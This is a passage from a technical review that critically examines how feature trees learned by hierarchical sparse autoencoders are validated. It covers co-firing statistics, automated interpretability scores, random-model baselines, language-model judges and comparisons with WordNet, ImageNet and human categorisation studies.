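This puts the requirement in tension with Tree SAE, whose loss pushes parent and child vectors towards right angles. Two features can be related under Cao and colleagues' definition but unrelated under Shen and colleagues' definition, so a count of valid links means little without stating which definition was used.

### Firing statistics of the feature-forest SAE

Luo and colleagues measure how often linked features fire together, rather than using probes. They compare the feature-forest SAE with their post-hoc baseline, which uses the same rule for choosing parents. In the table, the feature-forest SAE comes first in each pair of figures, and L0 is about 50 throughout.

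| Model and layer | Parent fires, given child | Child fires, given parent | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.752 / 0.651 | 0.403 / 0.331 | 23.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.769 / 0.662 | 0.432 / 0.343 | 21.3 / 36.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.800 / 0.729 | 0.461 / 0.395 | 19.4 / 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 / 0.309 | 0.197 / 0.179 | 28.7 / 46.4 |

The first column shows activation coverage, averaged over all links. The feature-forest SAE does better than the post-hoc trees in every row, and Luo and colleagues describe their results as consistent across models. However, the level of coverage differs between the two models, and they don't explain why. On Qwen3-4B, the average child fires without its parent about 65% of the time. If each child were a kind of its parent, as a corgi is a kind of dog, this would never happen.

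Even the Qwen links are probably not due to chance. With 50 of 2,048 features active per token, the average feature in the smallest dictionary fires on 2.4% of tokens, and the average is lower in the larger dictionaries. If the Qwen dictionaries have the same sizes and parents fire about as often as other features, coverage of 0.347 is at least 14 times what chance would give. But some parents could fire much more often than average, which would raise the coverage expected by chance, and Luo and colleagues don't correct for base rates.

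Luo and colleagues treat a higher probability of the child given the parent as better, but this probability should be low for a broad category. If a parent has ten children that never fire together, each can account for at most a tenth of the parent's firings on average. In layer 13, the probability of the parent given the child is 0.769 and the probability of the child given the parent is 0.432, which suggests that a typical parent fires only about 1.8 times as often as its child. The dictionary sizes make this likely, because each dictionary is twice as large as the one above it and 20% of features have no parent, which leaves an average of 1.6 children per possible parent. A step in this tree is much smaller than the step from corgi to dog in a taxonomy with more than a hundred breeds.

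The Hamming distance is the count of wrong predictions described earlier, under the rule that a parent fires exactly when at least one of its children does. It counts both cases where a parent fires alone and cases where a child fires without its parent. It also grows almost in proportion to L0. For the feature-forest SAE on layer 13, it is 36.2 at an L0 of 80 and 46.3 at an L0 of 100. That pattern would fit a count of errors per token within one level. If so, always predicting that no parent fires would produce at most about 50 errors at an L0 of 50, and the post-hoc tree for Qwen, with 46.4, would be hardly better.

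Children of the same parent should also fire on different tokens if they stand for separate kinds. Luo and colleagues found that siblings in their trees fired together no more often than in the baseline. In Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues report an average co-firing rate below 3% for siblings and take this as a sign that the children are diverse. But rare features seldom fire together whether or not they are related, so a low rate needs to be compared with the rate for unrelated features that fire equally often.

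### Agreement that training produces

The comparison with post-hoc trees favours the feature-forest SAE because its constraint loss pushes parents and children to fire together, and the statistics measure how often they do. Better scores than independent dictionaries show that the training works, but they are much weaker evidence that the language model had this hierarchy before anyone trained an autoencoder on it.

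Luo and colleagues tested a variant that gives an idea of how much training contributes. It fixed each feature's parent early in training, so only the features could adapt afterwards. Its Hamming distance was 24.2, compared with 21.3 for the full method and 36.1 for the post-hoc tree, so it kept about 80% of the full method's improvement over the post-hoc tree. The early guess at parents relied on similarity between partly trained features, so the model's own structure may have shaped it.

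In another variant, every feature had to have a parent, and the distance was 24.0. Luo and colleagues conclude that leaving 20% of features without a parent captures the model's hierarchy better, but dropping the worst matches would tend to improve an average agreement score anyway. A third variant allowed at most two children per parent, and the distance was 22.8. They infer that concepts in language models naturally divide into more than two branches. This is weak evidence for a claim about language models, because the difference is only 1.5 and training directly improves the measure.

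A better argument for the feature-forest SAE is that it reconstructs activations about as well as independent dictionaries do. If the links went against the structure of the activations, enforcing them should make reconstruction worse. However, a large dictionary can often reconstruct the same activations in several ways, and a light constraint may only select the solution in which linked features fire together.

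Coverage is a completely circular test in Tree SAE and H-SAE, because every assigned pair has a coverage of 1 by construction. The reconstruction condition is less circular, but it still depends on training, since Tree SAE's summed loss favours pairs that meet it, at least in the simple case covered by the earlier proof. The gate may also make the probe test easier to pass. A child fires only where its parent does, so the parent's direction can help the probe predict when the child fires. Even so, Cao and colleagues find violations among the tree's own links, so the probe test can identify bad links in a gated tree, which coverage cannot.

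## Do language-model judges and interpretability scores confirm the trees?

Firing statistics and probes can show that two features are related inside an autoencoder, but not whether a reader would recognise one as a narrower case of the other. Checking thousands of features by hand would take too long, so researchers usually use a language model to score how well a written explanation fits a single feature, or to judge whether two linked features are parent and child. Only these judgements test the links, but most published numbers are scores for single features.

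### How a single feature gets its score

An automated interpretability score measures how well an explanation predicts when a feature fires. Producing one takes four steps:

1. Collect passages on which the feature fires, with the firing tokens marked.
2. Show some of them to a language model, which writes a short explanation, such as "names of dog breeds".
3. Give a language model the explanation and some other passages, and have it predict where the feature fires.
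4. Compare the predictions with the actual firings.

Versions of the method differ mainly in the third step. In Bills and colleagues' 2023 version, the model predicts how strongly the feature fires at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues proposed versions that need less compute. In one, called fuzzing, the model is given passages with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens.

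Researchers often report fuzzing results as an AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen correct highlight above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Suppose the model rates three correct highlights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three incorrect ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The correct highlight has the higher rating in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

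Each of these steps involves only one feature, so moving every child in a finished tree to a random parent would not change any of the scores. The time-words and party-names features in Cao and colleagues' false link are both easy to explain, so both could score well.

### Scores for features in trees

Luo and colleagues scored each level of the feature-forest SAE and its baseline with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders.

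| Features | Feature-forest SAE | Independent autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.807 | 0.813 |
| 4,096 | 0.814 | 0.829 |
| 8,192 | 0.859 | 0.854 |
| 16,384 | 0.869 | 0.861 |

Averaged over the four sizes, the two designs' scores differ by only 0.002. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the links don't make individual features harder to interpret.

Dictionary size makes a larger difference. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the score rises by 0.062 with links and 0.048 without them. The features at the top of the forest, which should represent the broadest concepts, are therefore the hardest to explain.

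Luo and colleagues also found that root features (those without a parent) scored 2.49% higher on average when they had several children than when they had one. They compare this to the gain from enlarging an ordinary dictionary from 16,000 to 64,000 features. They call the result preliminary evidence in one place, but state in another that the number of children predicts how clear a feature's meaning is. The cautious wording is safer because they don't break the comparison down by level. Roots can occur at several levels, and scores differ more between levels than between these two groups of roots. Even if the effect is real, it concerns how clear the parent's meaning is, not whether its children belong under it.

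For Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues scored 200 randomly chosen features per autoencoder by having a language model rank passages according to how strongly each feature should fire. The two-layer and four-layer versions of Tree SAE both matched the nested autoencoder. The ordinary top-k autoencoder was competitive but slightly worse at an L0 of 80, and matching pursuit scored lowest. Tree SAE did better than the nested autoencoder with 6,144 features and about equally well with 49,152, although its four-layer version did slightly worse than before at the larger size.

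These averages mostly reflect narrow features. In the four-layer Tree SAE, the first layer has 1,536 of the 24,576 features, so a random sample of 200 would include only about 12 from that layer. A tree could therefore have poor features at the top and still get a good average.

### High scores from untrained models

A high score might at least show that a feature reflects something the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained top-k autoencoders on several versions of each:

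- the normal, trained model
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a model with the same kind of random weights, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so that the same word never looks the same twice

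Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens and had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Heap and colleagues scored 100 random features from each autoencoder by fuzzing, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as both explainer and predictor.

The models with random weights scored close to the trained model and far above the control. The pattern held across model sizes and layers, and repeating part of the experiment with a billion training tokens gave similar results. Heap and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with four active features and a dictionary only twice as wide as the activation. It reconstructed activations clearly worse, but its interpretability scores were about the same.

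Even an untrained model, which has learned nothing about dogs, gives every occurrence of the word "dog" the same input vector. If its random layers leave that vector recognisable, an autoencoder can learn a feature for the word that is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues consider two reasons why this could work so well. The input may already consist of overlapping directions that random layers preserve, or the random layers may themselves make activations easier to break into a few pieces. Their small experiments gave some support to both reasons but didn't settle which matters more.

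The features did differ in a way that the scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's firing spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feature's total firing that falls on a given token. A feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on "small", "large", "tiny" and "huge" has 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there are more abstract. In models with random weights, entropy was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

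In the random models, features that fired on more varied tokens tended to have lower scores. The trend was weaker in trained models, because some of their features fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. A feature for a broad category should have both properties. Reporting token entropy and score together for each level of a tree would therefore be more informative than reporting only an average score.

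The examples also show that an explanation can make a feature look broader than it is. In one random model, a feature's strongest firings were all on the word "small", but the explanation covered adjectives of size and the things they describe. In another, a feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model explained it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Someone checking links by comparing explanations might accept the "small" feature as the parent of a feature for "large".

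Heap and colleagues narrowed their conclusions from these results over time. In the first version, they suggested that autoencoders may offer limited insight into what a model computes. In the later version, they state that high average scores are not enough to prove that autoencoders find meaningful features in trained models, but that the result doesn't mean autoencoders fail to find them. They also note that they tested one family of models and one explainer. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they recommend routinely comparing scores with those from randomised models.

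A related experiment kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried three restrictions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors keep their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors keep theirs, so that training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
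- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder vector can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.

In the main comparison, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. The comparison comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs.

Freezing the encoder is the strictest of these tests, because random vectors then largely determine which texts activate each feature. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature fires, and the interpretability score depends only on firing. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some learned direction, which is far from random in 2,304 dimensions.

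Even so, fully trained and partly random autoencoders differ by only 0.03 on this score, so it has limited ability to distinguish good designs. The feature-forest SAE and its baseline differ by at most 0.015 at any size. The two studies used different settings, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but similar scores are weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

### What the H-SAE researchers did instead

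Muchane and colleagues published no automated scores for H-SAE. They describe such scores as misleading, particularly for abstract features, and cite the first version of Heap and colleagues' paper. This is a serious problem for H-SAE because its parent features are supposed to be abstract. They relied instead on the first-letter test, a comparison across languages and a large set of examples to read.

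In the comparison across languages, Muchane and colleagues count how many of the eight strongest features in each language are missing from the other language's eight. The total is 0 if the two sets of features are the same and 16 if they share none.

| Languages | H-SAE | Flat autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 8.448 | 9.772 |
| English and Spanish | 8.190 | 9.598 |
| English and German | 9.372 | 10.938 |
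| French and Spanish | 5.748 | 7.170 |
| French and German | 7.306 | 9.038 |
| Spanish and German | 7.476 | 9.270 |

The advantage of this test is that no language model has to judge what a feature means. The only one involved, Gemini 2.0 Flash, does the translation.

The translations are closer to each other than to the English original, possibly because of the passages used. These are excerpts of 16 to 48 tokens, and word order differs between languages, so a translation may end on a word that doesn't correspond to the last word of the original. In that case the features should differ. The comparison between H-SAE and the flat autoencoder is still fair, because both processed the same text, but the test can't show how many duplicates remain.

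The comparison also can't show that the hierarchy caused the improvement. H-SAE's training used the orthogonality penalty, which discourages duplicate parents, while the flat autoencoder's training used a different loss to prevent dead features. Adding the penalty to a flat autoencoder would show how much of the gain comes from the tree. Like an interpretability score, the comparison's result would be the same if the children were under the wrong parents.

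Muchane and colleagues judge the links between parent and child features by reading examples. One parent responds to question words and has children for "what", "where" and "who". On the vectors for output tokens, "Chicago" activates a parent for US states and a child for Midwestern ones. In both examples, the children are narrower cases of their parents. In a third example, involving Peyo, the creator of the Smurfs, the parent responds to words that sound like "pay" and the child to the token "Pey". This link also makes sense to a reader, but it is based on sound and spelling rather than a category of things.

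Muchane and colleagues provide hundreds of such examples and conclude that H-SAE clearly learns a hierarchy of meanings. For the main model, however, they chose examples in which the child fires strongly. On the output-token vectors, they found that the child usually doesn't fire strongly. The examples therefore show that H-SAE can learn sensible links, but not how often it does.

### Asking a judge about the link

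Luo and colleagues tried to measure how often links make sense. They drew 5,000 parent-child pairs at random from the feature-forest SAE. For each feature, they collected the ten passages of held-out text on which it fired most strongly, plus five more sampled with probability proportional to firing strength. For each pair, they gave both features' passages, with the firing tokens marked, to the language model Qwen3-Max.

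Luo and colleagues asked Qwen3-Max whether one feature was the child of another, defining a child as a feature whose concept is a subset or a more specific version of the parent's. The model had to answer yes or no with high, medium or low confidence, and give no reasons. It accepted more links from the feature-forest SAE than from the post-hoc forest built from independent dictionaries. Luo and colleagues call this difference significant and take its agreement with the firing statistics as strong evidence that the structure is faithful to the model.

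With 5,000 pairs, the standard error of a yes-rate is at most about 0.7 percentage points, so the judge's own mistakes matter more than sampling error. Suppose a share t of the links is valid, and the judge accepts a share s of the valid links and a share f of the invalid ones. The yes-rate is then

st + f(1 − t)

A hypothetical judge accepts 60% of all the links in a tree, including 90% of the valid ones. The share of links that are valid is then 62.5% if the judge accepts 10% of invalid links, but only 40% if it accepts 40% of them.

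A comparison between two forests is more robust. If the judge accepts valid links at the same rate s in both forests, and invalid links at the same rate f, their yes-rates differ by (s − f)(t₁ − t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the shares of links that are valid. The forest with the larger share of valid links therefore has the higher yes-rate as long as s > f. This gives some support to the claim that links learned during training are better than links added afterwards, but the test can't show what share of the links is valid.

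### What a yes can mean

The judge has to decide only whether one of the two features is narrower than the other, and the prompt doesn't identify which one the forest treats as the parent. The correct answer would therefore be yes even if the forest made a feature for commas the parent of a feature for punctuation in general. A stricter test would have the judge pick the narrower feature and would count the link as valid only if that feature was the child in the forest.

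Another problem is that the judge may accept copies, which are pairs of features that fire on the same things. Each concept in such a pair is technically a subset of the other, and the prompt doesn't tell the judge to reject these pairs. Copies may be more common in the feature-forest SAE than in the post-hoc forest, because when a parent has only one child, the constraint loss is lowest if the two contribute exactly the same thing. Possible parents have about 1.6 children on average, so many parents probably have just one. If copies are more common in the feature-forest SAE, f would differ between the two forests, and part of the difference in yes-rates could come from copies.

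The judge may also accept a shared topic as inclusion. One of Luo and colleagues' trees has a root for writing and language, with children for writing, written material, reading and text content. Reading belongs to the topic of language, but whether it is a subset of "writing and language" depends on how one describes the root. The prompt also states that features can respond to words or parts of words, so a judge that followed it perfectly would accept spelling links, such as capital L under L.

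The judge sees few weak firings because of how the passages are selected. Suppose a feature fires at a strength of 10 on 100 passages that fit its label, and at 0.5 on 1,000 passages that don't. Weak firings make up 91% of the feature's firings, but the ten strongest passages include none of them, and each of the five sampled passages has a one-in-three chance of being weak. On average, the judge would see fewer than two weak passages out of 15.

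This can help the judge reject false links. The time-words feature fires only weakly on party names, so its passages would mostly contain time words, and a judge would probably not accept party names as a narrower case. But Luo and colleagues collect the passages for each feature separately, so the judge isn't shown whether the parent fires on the child's passages. If a dogs feature never fires on corgis because of absorption, its strongest passages would still be about dogs, and the judge would probably accept the link. The judge and activation coverage can therefore fail on opposite cases. It would be useful to know how often a link passes both tests, but Luo and colleagues report only separate averages.

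All of the verdicts come from one language model. The post-hoc forest is the only comparison that Luo and colleagues describe, and they report no check against human raters. They could have estimated the judge's error rate with a few additional sets of pairs:

| Check | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Two features chosen at random | The judge accepts unrelated features |
| Two children of the same parent | The judge accepts a shared topic as inclusion |
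| Two nearly identical features | The judge accepts copies |
| The same pair in the opposite order | The answer depends on which feature comes first |
| A sample that people also rate | The judge's idea of a narrower concept differs from theirs |

The sibling check would be especially useful because children of the same parent often share a topic, but neither contains the other. The features for daily and longer timescales under Luo and colleagues' root for time are an example. If the judge accepted sibling pairs nearly as often as parent-child pairs, its verdicts would mostly reflect topic. If it rejected nearly all sibling pairs, the yes-rate would be much better evidence of a hierarchy.

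## Do the trees match categories that people drew up independently?

Testing whether a feature tree matches an independent taxonomy such as WordNet requires features learned without labels. Most published comparisons between language models and WordNet instead start from known categories and look for a vector that fits each one.

### Vectors for known categories

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, work out how a language model should represent a hierarchy. They study the model's last step, which takes the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for each token in the vocabulary. A larger product makes the token more likely. They rescale both sets of vectors in a way that leaves the model's predictions unchanged but puts concepts that can vary freely, such as language and sex, at right angles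 to each other.

A category here is a set of tokens, and "mammal" is below "animal" because every mammal token is also an animal token. A vector represents "animal" if adding it to the text vector makes animal tokens more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird tokens. Park and colleagues prove that, with a suitable choice of origin, such a vector has the same inner product with the vector of every animal token, such as "cat" or "dog", and an inner product of zero with the vectors of all other tokens.

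Their result about hierarchies is

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

where ℓ is the vector for a category. The mammal vector is the animal vector plus an offset at right angles to it. In a toy space, animal could be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0) and dog (2, 1, 1.5). Each step down keeps the earlier components and adds a new one. The cosine similarity is 0.89 between animal and mammal but only 0.74 between animal and dog, so it falls with distance in the hierarchy.

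To test this, Park and colleagues fitted vectors for more than 900 WordNet categories in Gemma and LLaMA-3. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* gives the fitting formula. It averages a category's rescaled token vectors to get m, then finds a unit vector g that gives less weight to dimensions in which those tokens vary a lot. The category's vector is (g · m)g.

Park and colleagues report that the arrangement of these vectors agrees with WordNet's hierarchy. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), who presented the work at a conference under the same title, compared the cosine similarities between Gemma-2B's category vectors with the number of steps between the categories in WordNet. They used the similarities between shuffled vectors as a baseline and checked the right angles across the full WordNet hierarchy.

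### What shared tokens can produce

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, argues that the right angles are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". The paper reports similar geometry for random categories and for the token vectors of an untrained model.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a category has 100 tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. Random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions come close to this, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Let any 20 of the tokens form a subcategory, and let each category's vector be the average of its tokens' vectors. The broad vector has a squared length of 1/100. Its dot product with the narrow vector is also 1/100, because the 20 tokens are in both averages. The narrow vector minus the broad one is therefore at right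 angles to the broad one, exactly as in the formula for animals and mammals.

The 100 tokens could be a random mixture of kitchen tools, verbs and surnames. Park and colleagues' formula is more complicated than a plain average, but it also computes the broad category's vector from tokens that include all of the narrow category's tokens. Shuffling only the finished vectors among categories would not reveal the problem, because it also separates each category's vector from that of the parent whose tokens it shares.

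Similarity between sibling categories, such as birds and fish, is better evidence. Birds and fish share no tokens, so their vectors would be at right angles in the random case, but they should be similar if both contain the animal vector. Choe and colleagues' comparison with WordNet distances includes such pairs, so the objection weakens the claim about right angles more than the claim that related categories lie close together.

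### Word statistics as a source of the hierarchy

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, avoid the problem of shared tokens by using one word for each category. The category of animals is just the vector for "animal". Their explanation starts from how often two words occur near each other in text. If words i and j have frequencies Pᵢ and Pⱼ and occur together with frequency Pᵢⱼ, the measure is

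M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

M is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 for words that occur together three times as often. Nava and Wyart found that M falls roughly exponentially with distance in WordNet. On the curve they use for a small tree of organisms, a word and its direct parent occur together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, siblings about 1.2 times as often, and words four steps apart hardly more often than chance.

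Word2vec, a much older and simpler method than a language model, builds its word vectors almost entirely from such statistics. Nava and Wyart prove that if M depends only on distance in a regular tree and falls as distance grows, the main directions of variation among the word vectors follow the tree from coarse to fine. In their example, "organism" splits into "plant" and "animal", "plant" splits into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" splits into "bird" and "fish". All seven words share the first direction. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. With the curve they chose for M, the split between plants and animals accounts for a variance of about 2.7 and each finer split for about 1.8.

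Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word2vec vectors for many small trees drawn from WordNet, and in Gemma 2B's output-token vectors. They conclude that the geometry is real but doesn't require a mechanism in the model that is specific to hierarchies.

WordNet's taxonomy leaves a trace in ordinary text that an autoencoder could pick up, which makes a match between feature trees and WordNet more plausible. But words also often occur together because they share a topic, as marriage and divorce do, or dogs and leashes. Nava and Wyart select their words from WordNet's noun hierarchy and treat any co-occurrence that distance doesn't explain as noise. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text isn't limited to selected words, and topical associations are as useful for reducing its reconstruction loss as kind-of relations.

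### From fitted vectors to features

A vector fitted to a known category shows that the model's activations contain information about it, but an autoencoder may still have no feature for that category. In the first-letter test, for example, no feature matched the probe. Even if every category had its own feature, a method could still link the features wrongly.

Park and colleagues' method also applies to a different part of the model than most feature trees do. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method covers only the output layer and concepts that fit into a single token, so it can't handle Babe Ruth as a baseball player, for example. The paper therefore studies hierarchies of named people and things across the model's middle layers, where the autoencoders behind most feature trees get their activations.

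*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to scoring a tree, because it checks individual links between concepts against those in WordNet. It fits a direction for each of many attributes and infers that one concept falls under another if the first projects strongly onto the directions for the second's attributes. The best F1 scores were 77.1 out of 100 for animals in LLaMA and 75.6 for food in Gemma. A random baseline and a simpler method based on averages both did worse in every subject area.

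These scores suggest that a researcher who supplies the concepts and attributes can recover much of WordNet's hierarchy from a language model. They could serve as a rough target for feature trees, though a method that builds such a tree has to find the concepts as well as the links between them.

The paper also reports a search for the nearest broader concept that covers both members of a pair. For sparrow and robin, one result was "avian", which agrees with WordNet. For dog and wolf, one result was "predator". WordNet puts both animals under "canine", so "predator" would count as an error in a strict comparison, although many people would accept it.

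### Image features and the ImageNet hierarchy

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared a human taxonomy with features learned without category labels. They used DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone. For each of its 40 layers, they trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on the class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image. The images came from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

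For each feature, Olson and colleagues listed the classes on which it fires and found the narrowest WordNet category that contains them all. They then computed two numbers:

- **Height:** the average number of steps from the classes up to that category.
- **Ontological coverage:** the number of classes on which the feature fires, divided by the number of ImageNet classes in the category.

Ontological coverage compares a feature with a category, while activation coverage compares two features. For example, ImageNet has two classes of corgi, Pembroke and Cardigan. A feature that fires only on these two has an ontological coverage of 1. If it also fires on beagles, the narrowest category containing all three classes is at least as broad as dogs, which has more than a hundred classes, so the coverage drops below 0.03. One stray class can therefore sharply lower the score of an otherwise good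 feature. Because a feature that fires on a single class always scores 1, Olson and colleagues look at both measures together.

At layer 24, most features fired either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. The most interesting exception fired on seven bird species and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies a category of 59 classes. Ninety features at layer 36 fired on more than one class and had a coverage of 1, including features for sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships.

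This is direct evidence that an autoencoder can find some human categories without being given them. But 90 features are only 0.7% of the dictionary, and a perfect score is easiest to get on small categories. ImageNet's only whales are the grey whale and the killer whale, so a whale feature needs to fire on just two classes. The two also look alike, and a feature for a shape or a background of open sea could fire on the same images. Olson and colleagues give no count for a shuffled hierarchy or for the model's own neurons, so it is hard to tell how much the autoencoder contributes.

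The choice of images may also bring the trees closer to WordNet, because ImageNet's classes come from WordNet and the autoencoder's training data therefore already reflect its divisions. An autoencoder trained on a random sample of photographs might allocate its features differently.

Olson and colleagues report in their results that later layers align better with the hierarchy, but say in their discussion that early layers do. The evidence supports the later layers, because the class token in early layers contains too little information for a classifier to tell the classes apart.

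They acknowledge that results from one model and one taxonomy may not generalise, and that the sparsity constraint may itself create artefacts. The study also doesn't link features to one another, which limits what it can show about feature trees. It shows that some features match categories, but doesn't test whether a whale feature would fall under a mammal feature.

### Sub-concepts checked against withheld labels

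In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) compare a hierarchy of concepts with labels that their method did not receive. They work with image classifiers that first predict concepts named by a person and then use those concepts to classify the image. They supply labels for only the broadest concepts. An autoencoder modelled on H-SAE then divides each broad concept into sub-concepts, such as apple, and those into finer ones, such as red apple.

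Hill and colleagues keep a bank of human-labelled concepts that the first classifier was never given. They match each of these to the discovered sub-concept that predicts it best, provided the AUROC is above 0.7. They then train a new classifier on the discovered concepts and use its predictions on test images to compute the final scores. The table shows the average AUROC for the new method, which finds two levels, and for two older methods.

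| Dataset | Label-free concept model | One discovered level | Two discovered levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD (handwritten digits) | none | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| SHAPES | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| PseudoKitchens-2 | none | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Only PseudoKitchens-2, a synthetic dataset of kitchen scenes, has labels for both discovered levels. On this dataset, sub-concepts scored 0.80 and finer concepts scored 0.79. Most of the finer concepts in the bank had a match in every run.

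These results show that an autoencoder can recover distinctions people make within a category they have already named. People supplied the top of the hierarchy, though, which is the part a feature tree has the most trouble with. The matching procedure also helps the score. Hill and colleagues drop discovered concepts that match nothing in the bank, so a method could produce many meaningless sub-concepts without changing its average score. They also decide in advance which parent each withheld concept belongs to and look for matches only there, so a sub-concept under the wrong parent counts as missing rather than as a false link.

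### Sorting the published example trees

For language models, Muchane et al. and Luo et al. rely largely on example trees to argue that the hierarchies are meaningful. The table sorts the children in nine examples by their relation to the parent. The first five parents come from H-SAE and the others from the feature-forest SAE.

| Parent | Kind-of | Part-whole | Topic | Word form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
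| Marriage | | | Divorce; engagement | Marriage itself |
| Bay Area | | Stanford | | |
| Airports | US airports | | Airport size | The token "airport" |
| Question words | "What"; "where"; "who" | | | |
| US states | Midwestern states | | | |
| Scientific disciplines | Names such as biology and physics | | | "Science" and "scientists" |
| Time | Daily spans; longer spans | | | |
| Daily spans | | Morning and afternoon | "Today" and "tonight" | The word "day" |
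| Longer spans | Week | | | Adverbs |

Nine of the 20 children are kinds of their parent, two are parts of it, four share its topic, and five depend on a word or its grammatical form. Some of these classifications are debatable. "Today" names a particular day, so it could count as a kind of daily span. The link from science, technology and research to scientific disciplines, which the table leaves out, could be kind-of or topical, depending on how one reads the parent's label.

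Even the nine links would not all count in a comparison with WordNet. Three of them involve question words, which are function words, and WordNet covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. WordNet also probably has no entry for US airports or Midwestern states, so it couldn't confirm those links even though they are sound.

The Bay Area example would fail for a different reason. According to *Prompt Engineering* (2025), WordNet puts particular people, countries and geographic entities at the ends of its branches, as instances of a type. Stanford would therefore go under university. It could not go under the Bay Area, because a particular place can have parts but not subtypes.

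The sorting is less certain because some of the texts that activate the features don't fit their labels. In Muchane and colleagues' marriage example, the engagement child's strongest activations include a passage about a proposed tie-up involving the software company Oracle, and the marriage child's include the place name Bridal Falls. Their example feature for US states fires on "Chicago", which is a city in a Midwestern state. Luo and colleagues call their own hand-assigned labels over-simplifications and warn that counter-examples may exist.

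Both teams chose which trees to publish, so nine in 20 is not an estimate for whole dictionaries. They probably picked trees that are easy to read, and the share of kind-of links could well be lower among the rest. Luo and colleagues describe the split between daily and longer spans as "aligned with human cognition". That is a fair description of that one split, but even in these hand-picked trees, more than half of the children would not belong in a taxonomy of kinds.

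### Why WordNet is only one standard

A tree can differ from WordNet and still match human categories, because people's categories don't all fit WordNet either. For example, WordNet's chain from dog to animal runs through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate, and few people use all of these in daily life.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed that people favour a middle level of categories, called the basic level. Most people call a picture of a corgi a dog, not a corgi or an animal. Members of a basic-level category share many attributes and differ clearly from members of neighbouring categories. Words for these categories are also common in text, so an autoencoder is more likely to learn a feature for dogs than one for canines or placentals. A tree that went from corgi to dog to animal would skip six of WordNet's levels but might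 be closer to how people think.

Rosch also found that membership is a matter of degree: people rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. WordNet has no such grades, and neither does Park and colleagues' theorem, in which every animal token has the same product with the animal vector. Features are graded because they fire at different strengths. A bird feature that fires weakly on penguins, or sometimes not at all, might match human judgement well, but the same behaviour would look like a defect in the link between the bird and penguin features if measured by activation coverage.

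People also sort the same things in several ways. Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy showed in 1999 that people group foods by type, such as fruit or bread, and by occasion, such as breakfast foods or snacks. Both groupings affect what people infer about a food. WordNet allows some overlap between categories, for example by listing dog under both canine and domestic animal, but a feature tree gives each feature only one parent.

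Human categories don't always nest consistently. In James Hampton's 1982 experiments, people tended to agree that a car seat is a kind of chair and that a chair is a kind of furniture, but not that a car seat is furniture. In a taxonomy, the third statement would follow from the other two.

Taxonomies also differ from each other, especially in their broadest categories. *Roget's Thesaurus as a Lexical Resource for Natural Language Processing* (2012) compares WordNet with Peter Mark Roget's 1852 thesaurus. Roget put a full table of abstract categories at the front to make the classification as useful as possible in practice. George Miller, who led the work on WordNet, doubted that people could agree on words for such categories, and WordNet lists its top categories only in its documentation. The test for a feature tree's broadest features should therefore be more lenient than the test for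 its narrow ones, because human experts don't agree on a standard for the broadest categories.

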